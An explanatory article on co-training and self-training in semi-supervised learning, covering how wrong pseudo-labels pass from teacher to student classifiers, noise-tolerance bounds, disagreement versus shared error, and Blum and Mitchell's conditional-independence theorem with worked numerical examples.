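# Error amplification in co-training and self-training: how pseudo-labels spread mistakes and when the error can be bounded

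## What co-training and self-training do

Co-training and self-training are two ways of building a classifier when few examples are labelled. A classifier is a program that assigns each example to a class. For instance, it might classify a web page as "course home page" or "something else". Ordinary supervised training fits the classifier to examples already labelled with the right class. People usually supply these labels, which is slow and expensive. Unlabelled examples are cheap to collect, since a web crawler can gather millions of pages.

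Both methods use unlabelled examples to supplement a small number of labelled ones. They train a first classifier on the existing labels, use it to guess labels for some of the unlabelled examples, and then train again on the original labels and the guesses together. These guesses are called pseudo-labels, and the next round of training treats them as true. A clean label is one that people take to be correct, usually because a person assigned it, and l stands for the number of clean labels. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, and nothing in the training set distinguishes them from the rest. Repeated training can improve or degrade the classifier, depending on how those mistakes affect later rounds.

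The methods are old but still in use. *Progressive Refinement* (2026) describes a training loop for recognising speech that switches between Mandarin and English. An initial model, trained on the two languages separately, transcribes recordings of mixed speech, and later models train on the transcripts. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) uses pseudo-labels for a language model's written reasoning as well as its answers, and names wrong pseudo-labels as a cause of accumulating error.

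### The self-training loop

Self-training needs only one classifier. In their survey *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe the standard procedure as follows.

1. Train a classifier on the l clean labels.
2. Run it on the unlabelled examples and select some of its guesses, usually the most confident.
3. Move those examples into the training set, with the guesses as their labels.
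4. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when no unlabelled examples remain or none passes the selection rule.

A round is one pass through steps 2 to 4. Each round, indexed by i, adds u pseudo-labels. The teacher is the classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels in a round, and the student is the classifier that trains on them. In self-training, the student of one round becomes the teacher of the next.

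Step 2 selects only some of the guesses because, as Amini and colleagues note, the second classifier would perform identically to the first if the first labelled everything at once. It would learn to reproduce the first classifier's mistakes along with its correct answers. Adding labels a few at a time allows each new classifier to differ from the last, but doesn't guarantee that it will be better.

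### The co-training loop

Co-training uses two classifiers that look at different information about the same example. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced the method and applied it to finding the home pages of university courses. A web page can be described by the words on it or by the words in the links that point to it, which are often written by someone else. Each of these two sets of features is a view. The phrase "my advisor" in a link suggests that the link leads to a faculty member's page, whatever the page itself contains. If a classifier that uses link text can identify such pages, the text of those pages can train a classifier that uses page text. The second classifier can likewise provide training examples for the first.

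The data were 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities, all labelled by hand, of which 22% were course home pages. In each run Blum and Mitchell put 263 pages aside for testing. From the rest they drew 12 pages with their labels, 3 of them course pages (positive) and 9 not (negative), and hid the labels of the others. Then they ran this loop:

1. Draw a pool of 75 unlabelled pages at random.
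2. Train one classifier on the page text of the labelled set, and another on the link text of the same set.
3. Have each classifier pick from the pool the 1 page that it most confidently labels positive and the 3 that it most confidently labels negative.
4. Add these pages, with the labels the classifiers gave them, to the labelled set.
5. Refill the pool with 8 fresh pages and return to step 2, for 30 rounds in all.

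Both classifiers used naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently within a class. A third, combined classifier multiplied the probabilities from the other two. The first two classifiers chose pages from a small pool because earlier versions had let them choose from all the unlabelled pages and had done worse. This was presumably because the pages they chose were less typical.

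Thirty rounds at up to 8 labels each come to as many as 240 pseudo-labels, against 12 clean ones. By the end, then, about 95% of the training set could be guesswork. The test error, averaged over five random splits of the data, fell all the same:

| Classifier | Trained on the 12 clean labels only | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link text | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

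For comparison, a program that always answered "not a course page" would be wrong on 22% of pages. Co-training halved the page classifier's error and more than halved the combined classifier's error, but barely changed the link classifier's error. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words for a classifier to approximate the right rule well.

They note that this result comes from one data set and one target, and they could not explain the pattern. Their only baseline was training on the 12 clean labels. They did not run self-training on the same pages, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of having two views from the benefit of using pseudo-labels. The learning method also matters. Kiritchenko and Matwin, in *Email Classification with Co-Training*, found that support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, did significantly better than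 naive Bayes when co-trained to sort email.

Most data sets lack two natural views, so later variants of co-training get their two classifiers from a single set of features, for instance by using two different learning algorithms. According to *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?* (Du, Ling and Zhou, 2010), these variants need extra controls to stop the examples that one learner mislabels from building up in the other's training data.

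### One shared set, or an exchange

In step 4 of the web-page procedure, both classifiers add their pseudo-labels to one set, and both then train on all of it. Half of the pseudo-labels that the page classifier learns from are therefore its own earlier guesses, so the original algorithm is part co-training and part self-training.

Many later versions keep two training sets. Each learner starts with the clean labels and receives pseudo-labels only from the other learner. Wang and Zhou (2017) analyse this exchange version in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, and remark that leaving out a learner's own pseudo-labels reduces the risk of overfitting (fitting quirks of the training set at the expense of new examples). In the exchange version, a learner's mistake can return to it only if the other learner has picked it up first, whereas a shared set puts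 the mistake in the learner's own training data from the next round on.

Accounts of co-training often blur the difference between models that exchange pseudo-labels and models that train on a shared set. Amini and colleagues, for example, describe Blum and Mitchell's method as an exchange, but it used a shared set. Both designs are current. In *Beyond the Golden Teacher* (2026), a language model and a graph neural network (a classifier that uses the links between items) swap their most confident labels, and each treats the labels it receives as ground truth. The system in *Over-Tightening-Aware Pseudo-Labeling for Tight-Boundary Speaker Diarization* (2026), which works out who is speaking when in a recording, combines the outputs of two models into one set of pseudo-labels, then updates both models and a third on that set. Applying a theorem about co-training to a working system therefore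 requires first checking which design the theorem assumes.

### Error rate, disagreement and the best-fitting rule

A classifier's error rate is the probability that it mislabels a random example. The error rates of two learners are written e1 and e2. Measuring them requires clean labels, which are scarce. Disagreement, written d, is the probability that two classifiers give different labels to a random example. Running both classifiers on unlabelled examples and counting how often their labels differ gives an estimate of d.

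Disagreement between the classifiers gives only partial information about their error. Suppose that on a two-class task with 100 pages, the page classifier gets 6 wrong and the link classifier gets 12 wrong. If both are wrong on 2 of the same pages, they disagree on the other 4 and 10, for a total of 14. If the link classifier is wrong on all 6 of the pages the page classifier gets wrong, they disagree only on the link classifier's other 6 errors. The error rates are the same in both cases, but the shared error s, the probability that both classifiers are wrong on the same example, differs. Counting disagreements does not reveal s, because when both classifiers are wrong, they give the same answer.

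Most theorems about these loops assume that training is empirical risk minimisation, in which the learner chooses, from its candidate rules, or hypotheses, the one that contradicts the fewest labels in the training set. This is an idealisation, because Angluin and Laird (1988) proved in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that finding that hypothesis can be computationally intractable even for very simple families of rules, and naive Bayes does not select its hypothesis this way.

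Most of the theorems are PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds. A PAC bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the learned classifier's error rate is below a stated value ε. Angluin and Laird explain the two numbers with a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers. During training the official searches every traveller, so the labels are correct. The official will accept a rule that errs on at most 20% of travellers, so ε is 0.2. The smugglers seen during training may be untypical, and the official wants to be 98% sure that they are not, so δ is 0.02.

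If exactly right rule is among the N the official is considering, searching (1/ε) × ln(N/δ) travellers is enough, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the official can then choose any rule that fits all of them. For 1,000 rules, that is 55 travellers.

### How many wrong labels a learner can absorb

Now let some of the labels be wrong. The noise rate η is the fraction of labels in a training set that are wrong. With even one wrong label there may be no rule that fits everything, so the official has to settle for the rule that contradicts the fewest labels. Angluin and Laird showed that this works provided each label is wrong independently, with the same probability η, and η is below one half. In the form that Wang and Zhou give, the number of examples m that suffices is

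m ≥ 2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) × ln(2N/δ).

The factor (1 − 2η)² arises because noise shrinks the gap between how often a wrong rule and the true rule contradict the labels. The true rule contradicts a label only when the label is wrong, which happens at rate η. A rule with error rate e contradicts a label when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at rate e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η). A rule with error rate ε or more therefore contradicts the labels at a rate at least ε(1 − 2η) higher than the true rule does. The number of samples needed to tell two rates apart grows as one over the square of the gap between them.

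For the customs official, still with 1,000 rules, the figures are:

| Noise rate η | Multiplier 1/(1 − 2η)² | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 576 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1,600 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 3,598 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 14,392 |

(The first row is far above the 55 of the noise-free rule because the argument for noisy labels is looser and squares ε, so the fair comparison is between rows of the table.) *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* establishes a sample size that depends in the same way on the distance between η and one half, and shows that it cannot be improved much. The steep growth near one half is therefore not just the result of a loose proof.

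If a teacher's mistakes fall at random, a student trained on enough of its labels can become far more accurate than the teacher. When the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, the student needs about 2.8 times as many examples as it would with clean labels. This may be part of why the page classifier's error fell to 6.2% when half its pseudo-labels came from a link classifier that finished with an error of 11.6%. Selecting confident labels probably helped too.

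All of this depends on the mistakes being random. Angluin and Laird give a small example of what can happen when they aren't. Items come in two kinds, a and b, and both are truly positive. Kind a makes up 10% of the data and its labels are wrong 60% of the time; kind b makes up 90% and its labels are wrong 48% of the time. The average noise rate is 0.492, still under one half. But the true rule contradicts 49.2% of the labels, while the false rule "only b is positive" contradicts 47.2%. A learner that minimises contradictions will therefore pick the false rule, and more data makes that choice more certain.

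A teacher is a fixed rule, so it mislabels the same sort of page every time rather than making mistakes at random. If the student can adopt the teacher's rule exactly, that rule fits every pseudo-label, while the true labels differ from a fraction η of them. This is the ordinary situation in self-training, where teacher and student use the same features and the same method. Co-training can avoid this because the link classifier's mistakes depend on words that the page classifier doesn't use. If the views are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true label is known one view gives no further information about the other, then within each class those mistakes are random with respect to the page classifier's features. Blum and Mitchell built their theorem on that fact.

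The noise can still affect one class more than the other. In an extended version of their paper, Blum and Mitchell consider a teacher that mislabels two thirds of the positives and none of the negatives. On data like theirs, with 22% course pages, the overall noise rate would be 15%. Yet the rule "nothing is a course page" would contradict only about 7% of the labels, half as many as the correct rule would. Their remedy is to count errors as if the two classes were equally common. In the web-page experiment, the numbers of positive and negative labels that each classifier adds per round serve the same purpose, and the results were sensitive to these numbers.

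## How one learner's mistakes enter the other's training data

In one round of the exchange version of co-training, the student's training set holds l clean labels and u pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels come from a teacher with error rate e, which picked the u examples at random. The student then adopts the rule that contradicts the fewest of these labels. Whether it adopts the teacher's mistakes therefore depends on how many labels each candidate rule contradicts, which Wang and Zhou count while deriving their main theorem. They treat random picking as the worst case, which is justified only if the teacher's confident labels are at least as accurate as its labels in general.

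### The copying threshold

The true rule contradicts none of the clean labels. It contradicts a pseudo-label wherever the teacher is wrong, so u·e of them on average. Any other rule contradicts clean labels at the rate of its own error, and pseudo-labels at the rate at which it disagrees with the teacher. An exact copy of the teacher never disagrees with it, so the copy contradicts l·e labels in all. Copying therefore fits the data better than the truth when

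l·e < u·e, that is, when u > l.

The teacher's error rate cancels out, so the threshold is the same for a teacher that is wrong on 2% of examples as for one that is wrong on 30%, though the better teacher has fewer mistakes to pass on. The threshold is also easy to cross. In Blum and Mitchell's web-page experiment, each classifier supplied 4 pseudo-labels a round, starting from 12 clean labels. If the classifiers had exchanged labels instead of sharing a set, pseudo-labels would have outnumbered clean ones by the fourth of 30 rounds.

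*Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2007) gives a more general limit. If a student trains on l correctly labeled examples and u examples labeled by a teacher with error rate e, a rule with error rate b that disagrees with the teacher at a rate d below e fits the data worse than the truth only while u < l·b/(e − d). For an exact copy of the teacher, b = e and d = 0, so the threshold is u < l. The paper also proves that when u is far larger than l, the student becomes a near copy of the teacher.

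A student can also copy part of what the teacher does. Suppose that some region of the data, say course pages with an unusual layout, contains c clean labels and m pseudo-labels, and that the teacher is wrong on a fraction q of it. A rule that is wrong throughout the region and right elsewhere contradicts the c clean labels there and the m(1 − q) pseudo-labels that happen to be correct. The true rule contradicts the m·q that are wrong. Leaving out the labels elsewhere, which count equally against both, the wrong rule fits better when

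m(2q − 1) > c.

If the teacher is always wrong in the region, the inequality reduces to the earlier threshold, m > c, applied to that region alone. If the teacher is right there more than half the time, the inequality never holds, because the correct pseudo-labels outnumber the wrong ones.

A student can learn a teacher's mistake only if it can represent it, meaning that one of the student's candidate rules is wrong where the teacher is wrong and right elsewhere. For linear students and squared error, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the student inherits exactly the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest component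 of the teachers' error.

A student that copies its teacher usually contradicts fewer than l·e of the l clean labels, where e is the teacher's error rate on new examples, because the teacher was trained on those labels. Suppose the teacher errs on 20% of new examples but on only 5% of its training labels. A copy of it contradicts 0.05·l clean labels, while the correct classifier contradicts 0.2·u of the u pseudo-labels, so the copy fits the combined data better once u exceeds l/4. If the teacher fits every clean label, a single wrong pseudo-label is enough to make the copy fit better.

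Such a teacher makes its mistakes where no clean labels contradict them, and such gaps are common. If a region makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 clean labels has a 37% chance of missing it. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which each of ten small models trained on correct sums of up to 10 digits and then on its own answers to 11-digit sums, for which it had no clean labels. Among models that started below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, training on more of these answers (up to a million) led to worse results on both 11- and 12-digit sums. The amount had no clear effect on models that started above 98%.

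### Giving pseudo-labels less weight

Many training schemes multiply the penalty for contradicting a pseudo-label by a weight λ below 1. Copying a region then lowers the total penalty only when λm(2q − 1) > c. If the ratio of clean labels to pseudo-labels is the same in the region as in the rest of the data, the number of pseudo-labels needed is as follows.

| Share of the region that the teacher gets wrong | Threshold for u at full weight | Threshold for u at λ = 0.25 |
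|---|---|---|
| 100% | l | 4l |
| 90% | 1.25l | 5l |
| 75% | 2l | 8l |
| 60% | 5l | 20l |
| 50% or less | none | none |

A small weight λ also weakens the correct pseudo-labels, which are the reason for running the loop. Once λ falls below l/u, the u pseudo-labels together count for less than the l clean labels. Where c is zero, no positive weight helps, because nothing offsets the wrong pseudo-labels.

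A single weight for all pseudo-labels is also too crude because a teacher's labels vary in quality from image to image, as *Pseudo-Label Foreground Quality Weighting for Domain-Generalized Fundus Image Segmentation* (2026) points out for the task of outlining structures in photographs of the retina. If bad labels count as much as good ones, the student reproduces the teacher's errors.

*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) gets a similar effect in speech recognition without setting a weight by hand. Ordinary training pushes the student towards every word of the teacher's transcript, including the wrong ones. This method instead has the student produce several transcripts and rewards each for its closeness to the teacher's. If none of them contains the teacher's wrong word, all lose the same amount of reward and the penalty cancels out. A mistake therefore influences the student in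 proportion to p, the probability that the student would make it anyway. Even a weak student is protected, because it is "rarely wrong in exactly the same way as the teacher". The protection should therefore be weakest when teacher and student are nearly the same model, as they are in self-training.

### What agreement can hide

When the student has copied a mistake, the two learners agree on it. On a two-class task they agree when both are right or both are wrong. At least one of them is wrong with probability e1 + e2 − s, where s is the shared error, so both are right with probability 1 − e1 − e2 + s. Adding the probability s that both are wrong gives an agreement rate of 1 − e1 − e2 + 2s, as Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive. The disagreement is the remainder:

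d = e1 + e2 − 2s.

Wang and Zhou show that if the two learners' error rates, e1 and e2, are fixed, their rate of disagreement can range from the difference between e1 and e2 to their sum. A fall in disagreement can therefore mean that the learners are making fewer mistakes or that more of their mistakes are on the same examples.

In their 2007 experiments, which include both cases, Wang and Zhou report error rates and disagreement before co-training and after 50 or 60 rounds. The identity gives the shared error, s, from these figures. The values of s are approximate because Wang and Zhou measured disagreement on the training examples and errors on a test set. The rows below show the runs with the fewest clean labels. The course pages have two views, while on the other data sets a support vector machine and naive Bayes used the same features.

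| Data set | e1, e2 before | d before | s before | e1, e2 after | d after | s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course pages | 0.151, 0.179 | 0.157 | 0.087 | 0.119, 0.127 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Mushrooms | 0.173, 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.141 | 0.130, 0.134 | 0.027 | 0.119 |
| Chess endgames | 0.137, 0.220 | 0.175 | 0.091 | 0.134, 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.101 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.432, 0.433 | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.424, 0.424 | 0.084 | 0.382 |

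Ranking the tic-tac-toe and course-page runs by disagreement alone would put them in the wrong order. On tic-tac-toe, disagreement fell by more than half while the error rates hardly changed, and about two fifths of the new agreement was on wrong labels. On the course pages, disagreement barely changed, but the shared error fell by about 40%.

With more than two classes, two learners can both be wrong and still give different labels, so disagreement is at least e1 + e2 − 2s and some of the shared error shows up as disagreement. Adding learners doesn't reveal a mistake that all of them make. For numerical predictions, Li and Cai note that if the true values shift by some amount and every learner's error shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction, the predictions don't change. Unlabelled data therefore can't distinguish the two cases, however much is available.

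### A worked round

Suppose a student trains on 100 clean labels and 400 pseudo-labels from a teacher with an error rate of 0.2. Half of the teacher's errors fall in a region covering 10% of the data, where the teacher is always wrong, and the student can represent that region. The other half are scattered over the remaining 90%, at random with respect to the student's features. If the views were conditionally independent given the class, all of the teacher's mistakes would be random in this sense within each class.

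On average the region contains 10 clean labels and 40 pseudo-labels, all 40 of them wrong. Another 40 wrong pseudo-labels lie elsewhere.

| Rule | Clean labels contradicted | Pseudo-labels contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong in the region, right elsewhere | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Exact copy of the teacher | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The exact copy would fit best, but the student can't represent it because its features don't predict the scattered mistakes. Outside the region, 410 labels are correct and 40 are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to average out because they follow no pattern. Inside the region, 40 labels are wrong and 10 are correct. The student therefore adopts the middle rule. Its error rate is about 0.1, or somewhat higher if 500 labels are too few to identify the best rule reliably.

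So the student has half its teacher's error rate, and the teacher also makes every mistake the student has left. With e1 = 0.2, e2 = 0.1 and s = 0.1, they disagree on 0.1 of the examples, all of which the student gets right and the teacher gets wrong. When they swap roles, the former teacher receives labels that are wrong only where it was already wrong. If it learns from them as well as the student did, it loses its scattered mistakes too. Both learners then have an error rate of 0.1 and agree on everything, so further rounds of the exchange cannot correct the remaining mistakes.

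A lower weight would have made this error less likely. At λ = 0.2, the true rule has a weighted count of 16 on average and the region rule 18, and the learner chooses the rule with the lower count. But in about one in five random samples of 100 clean labels, 7 or fewer fall in the region, and the 40 wrong labels, with a total weight of 8, outweigh them. At λ = 0.1, the wrong labels have a total weight of 4, and the chance of drawing fewer than 4 clean labels in the region is below 1%.

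Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran nearly the same test on science questions. Their students were linear classifiers using all the features that a language model extracts from a question. When the teacher was a linear classifier restricted to some of those features, so that the student could reproduce it exactly, the student was barely more accurate than the teacher. When they instead took correct labels and flipped enough at random to match that teacher's accuracy, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random noise to a restricted teacher's labels, the student was about as accurate as the teacher had been without the noise.

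In another experiment, each question included a sentence stating the weak teacher's answer, which made copying trivial. Students then closed 0.2% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy they could reach with true labels, compared with about 20% without the added sentence.

A real teacher's mistakes tend to be a mixture of random and patterned ones. In *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?*, Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, sort 9,000 plotted curves into ten shapes. Its labels were 81.7% correct, and a student trained only on them reached 93.1% accuracy. When they replaced these labels with ones that were 80% correct and wrong purely at random, the student reached 99.5%. The 6.4-point gap is roughly how much accuracy the student lost because the teacher's mistakes had a pattern.

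Part of that pattern appeared among the cubic curves. GPT-4o called some of them concave or convex, but most of the similar curves nearby had the right label, and the student did not learn the mistake. In one cluster, GPT-4o called most of the cubic curves sigmoid, and the student did learn the mistake. This is an instance of the condition q > ½, with no clean labels to offset the wrong ones. More unlabelled data would not have helped. For linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that extra pseudo-labels can remove the error a student makes in fitting its teacher, but that the teacher's blind spots still limit the student.

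### Mistakes that shrink, stay put or grow

In the worked round, the student's error halved, even though people often describe this process as error accumulation. Averaging reduced the scattered mistakes but not the systematic ones.

A student that only reproduces its teacher's labels adds no new errors, but it corrects none either. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) show this for linear classifiers in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. A linear classifier that trains on its own labels already fits all of them, so unless something limits the size of its weights, the best it can do is scale them up, which leaves every prediction unchanged. They tested this on school portraits spanning several decades, updating a classifier period by period without new labels. Accuracy on the latest portraits was 84% with regularisation (a penalty that limits the weights) and 77% without it,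 and adding more examples did not close the gap.

Lee and colleagues found that their addition models became less accurate over successive rounds on sums the models had once mislabelled, so repetition entrenched those mistakes. Yet they often still learned longer sums correctly, treating the bad examples as exceptions.

Mistakes grow when the student generalises from them. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that reads the web and sorts noun phrases into categories, filed "internet cookies" under baked goods. Carnegie Mellon's *NELL* reports that this led to a chain of further mistakes in that category. NELL judges a noun partly by the phrases around it, so phrases about browser cookies could count as evidence that another noun was a baked good. According to Engadget's *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit* (2010), NELL soon "learned" that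 one could delete pastries. The researchers began spending a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors to correct.

Whether a mistake spreads seems to depend more on its pattern than on its frequency. Lee and colleagues injected wrong answers into their models' self-generated data and trained for five more rounds. Dropping digits or changing them by one, as the models themselves tend to do, did more damage than replacing answers with random numbers. The models tolerated noise up to a limit, which was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Above that limit, accuracy on sums of the next length collapsed.

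A small error can also look larger on harder examples without any such generalising. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained models to find routes through mazes by joining their own answers for single rooms. After twelve rounds, a model that started with 99.4% accuracy on one room averaged 80.9% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, and one that started at 79.9% averaged 19.4%. A joined route is wrong if any part is wrong, so much of this gap would appear even if no single-room mistake spread.

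*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) splits the error of repeated self-training in linear regression into a random part, which falls with every round, and a systematic part, which rises. Total error can therefore fall at first and then rise, so early improvement is not evidence that the systematic part is under control.

### The worst case over several rounds

If a student is wrong on an example, then either its teacher is wrong there too or the two of them disagree. So the student's error rate is at most the teacher's error rate plus their disagreement. This is the triangle inequality, which Wang and Zhou's 2007 paper uses to show that a near copy of the teacher has nearly the same error rate. Applied round after round, with h0 the first classifier and each later one trained on the labels of the one before, it gives

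error(ht) ≤ error(h0) + d(h0, h1) + d(h1, h2) + … + d(ht−1, ht).

Clean labels are needed only to measure the first classifier's error, not how often each later classifier disagrees with its teacher. If the first classifier is wrong on 10% of examples and each later one disagrees with its teacher on 2%, the error after ten rounds is at most 30%.

The bound counts every change of label as a new mistake, which is why it is so loose. In the worked round it allows the student an error rate of 0.3, when the true figure was 0.1. The inequality also runs the other way: the student's error can't be lower than the teacher's error minus their disagreement, which there was 0.2 − 0.1. The student sat exactly at that lower limit, because every change it made was a correction. Disagreement limits how far the error can move but doesn't give the direction. (Wang and Zhou's later bound over rounds extracts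 more from the same measurements, under further assumptions.)

Anyone who keeps the first classifier, h0, can replace the sum with the single term d(h0, ht). This term is never larger than the sum and is often much smaller, because it doesn't count labels that change and then change back. Both versions assume the data stay the same from round to round. Kumar and colleagues construct cases with drifting data in which the loss doubles every two rounds until it reaches one half, even with unlimited unlabelled examples.

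The terms add up, but their sum can grow faster than linearly because each term can be larger than the last. As an example with invented growth rates, suppose a region of mistakes initially covers 5% of the data. In one version, it grows each round by 10% of its current size, as the student extends the mistake to neighbouring examples. In the other, it grows by a fixed 0.5% of the data each round.

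| Round | Growing by 10% of its size | Gaining a fixed 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 33.6% | 15.0% |
| 30 | 87.2% | 20.0% |

A real region would run out of similar examples well before round 30. In the first round, both versions change the labels of 5 in every 1,000 examples, and they are still hard to tell apart after five rounds. At round 10, the faster version changes only about 13 labels per 1,000 from the previous round, but it already differs from the first classifier on 80 per 1,000.

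## Choosing learners whose mistakes are independent

A student copies its teacher's mistakes when those mistakes form a pattern in the student's features, so the same teacher can be safe for one student and harmful for another. The first decision in setting up a co-training loop is therefore where the second learner will come from.

### Sources of a second learner

The original way to get independent mistakes is to give each learner a different view of the data. Blum and Mitchell use web pages and the links to them as two views. They also suggest spotting a president in television footage by face and by voice, and having a robot recognise open doorways by camera, sonar and laser. They reinterpret an older method for deciding whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory as using two views. One is the document in which the word appears, since a document rarely uses the word in both senses,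 and the other is the wording around it.

When the data have only one set of features, a practitioner can split the features artificially, train two different algorithms on all of them, or run one algorithm with two configurations. A practitioner can also use a model already trained on other data, such as a language model.

Wang and Zhou argue that the source of the disagreement between the two initial learners doesn't matter as long as they disagree enough. They guarantee that both learners will improve only if the initial disagreement d exceeds both e1 + e2/2 and e2 + e1/2, where e1 and e2 are the learners' error rates. On a two-class task, d = e1 + e2 − 2s, where s is the rate at which both learners are wrong, so s must be less than a quarter of e1 and of e2. This means that fewer than one in four of each learner's mistakes can be shared with the other.

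Such pairs of rules exist for any two error rates below one half. Wang and Zhou prove this by constructing the second rule from the first one's mistakes, which requires the true labels. The proof doesn't guarantee that two real algorithms, trained on the same features and the same few clean labels, will differ in this way. If a course page resembles a personal home page, both algorithms receive the same misleading words.

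### Blum and Mitchell's theorem

Blum and Mitchell proved that a student can learn from a poor teacher if each sees a different view and the two views are conditionally independent given the class. They described the teacher's mistakes as noise, showed that this noise leaves some information in the labels, and converted the noise into a kind that learners are known to tolerate.

Let p be the share of examples that are positive, r the share that the teacher labels positive, and t the share of those labeled positive that really are. The teacher is "weakly useful" if r is at least some small amount γ and t exceeds p by at least γ. Even a rule based on a single word can meet this definition. For example, the rule "a page containing 'handouts' is a course page" is weakly useful if the word isn't too rare and course pages are noticeably more common among pages that contain it than among all pages.

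The teacher then makes two kinds of mistake. It calls a positive example negative with probability α, and a negative example positive with probability β:

α = 1 − t·r/p  and  β = (1 − t)·r/(1 − p).

The proof needs conditional independence at this step because it gives every positive example the same chance α of being mislabeled, and every negative example the same chance β, regardless of the example's features in the student's view.

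Take a balanced task, with p = 0.5, and a teacher that says "positive" on 20% of examples and is right 70% of the time when it does. Out of 1,000 examples, the counts are:

| | Teacher says positive | Teacher says negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 140 | 360 | 500 |
| Truly negative | 60 | 440 | 500 |

The teacher mislabels 360 of the 500 positives (α = 0.72) and 60 of the 500 negatives (β = 0.12), so 42% of its labels are wrong. Still, it labels 28% of positives but only 12% of negatives as positive, and a student can use that gap of 16 percentage points.

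That gap is 1 − α − β, so it vanishes when α + β = 1, where the teacher says "positive" equally often in both classes. Substituting the definitions gives

α + β = 1 − r(t − p)/(p(1 − p)).

For a weakly useful teacher, r and t − p are both at least γ. Since p(1 − p) is at most one quarter, the sum is at most 1 − 4γ². In the example it is 0.84.

Even when the two noise rates sum to less than 1, the rule that contradicts the fewest labels can be the wrong one. Here the true rule contradicts 420 of the 1,000 labels, and "nothing is positive" contradicts only 200. Blum and Mitchell's proof corrects for this by adding noise. The learner randomly flips some labels of the less reliable kind until both classes have the same noise rate. In this example, it changes each "negative" label to "positive" with probability (α − β)/(1 + α − β) = 0.375. The noise rate among positives falls from 0.72 to 0.72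 × 0.625 = 0.45, and the noise rate among negatives rises from 0.12 to 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.375 = 0.45. More labels are now wrong, but both classes have the same noise rate, which is the case Angluin and Laird's result covers, and that rate is below one half.

A learner that doesn't know α and β can try every possible number of flips, train on each version, and compare the resulting rules on separate data. Blum and Mitchell's other remedy is simpler and also works here. It counts errors as if the two classes were equally common, so the true rule contradicts 37.5% of the labels (the average of 30% and 45%), while "nothing is positive" contradicts 50%.

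The number of labels needed can still be very large. With a noise rate η of 0.45, Angluin and Laird's multiplier 1/(1 − 2η)² is 100, so the customs official who needed 576 clean labels would need about 57,600 pseudo-labels. The same calculation gives the following results for other teachers on a balanced task.

| Says "positive" on | Right when it does | α | β | α + β | Noise rate after flipping | Multiplier |
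|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 25 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 100 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 560 |

The last teacher is precise but does the most harm, because every positive it misses is labelled negative. A loop that leaves such examples unlabelled avoids much of this harm.

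With enough unlabelled data, the student can reach any accuracy below 100%, provided that its own view is enough to determine the class and its family of rules is learnable under random noise. The theorem covers only one round, in which one teacher labels a large set and one student trains on it, so mistakes can't carry over from round to round.

### How strong the assumption is

Conditional independence requires that, within each class, nothing in one view helps predict anything in the other. Suppose that half of the 500 positives above are programming courses and half are theory courses, and that the teacher, which reads link text, recognises only programming courses. It still labels 140 positives correctly, so α is still 0.72 and β is still 0.12. But the student can tell the two kinds of course apart from the page text. For programming courses the rate of wrong labels is 110/250 = 0.44.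 For theory courses it is 1, and adding β takes the sum to 1.12, which means that the teacher labels theory courses positive less often than it does non-courses. After the same random flipping, 62.5% of theory courses still have the label "negative". The student learns that they aren't courses and ends up wrong on a quarter of all examples, however many pseudo-labels it gets. The sum has to stay below 1 in every group that the student can tell apart, and conditional independence guarantees this by making the rates the same in all of them.

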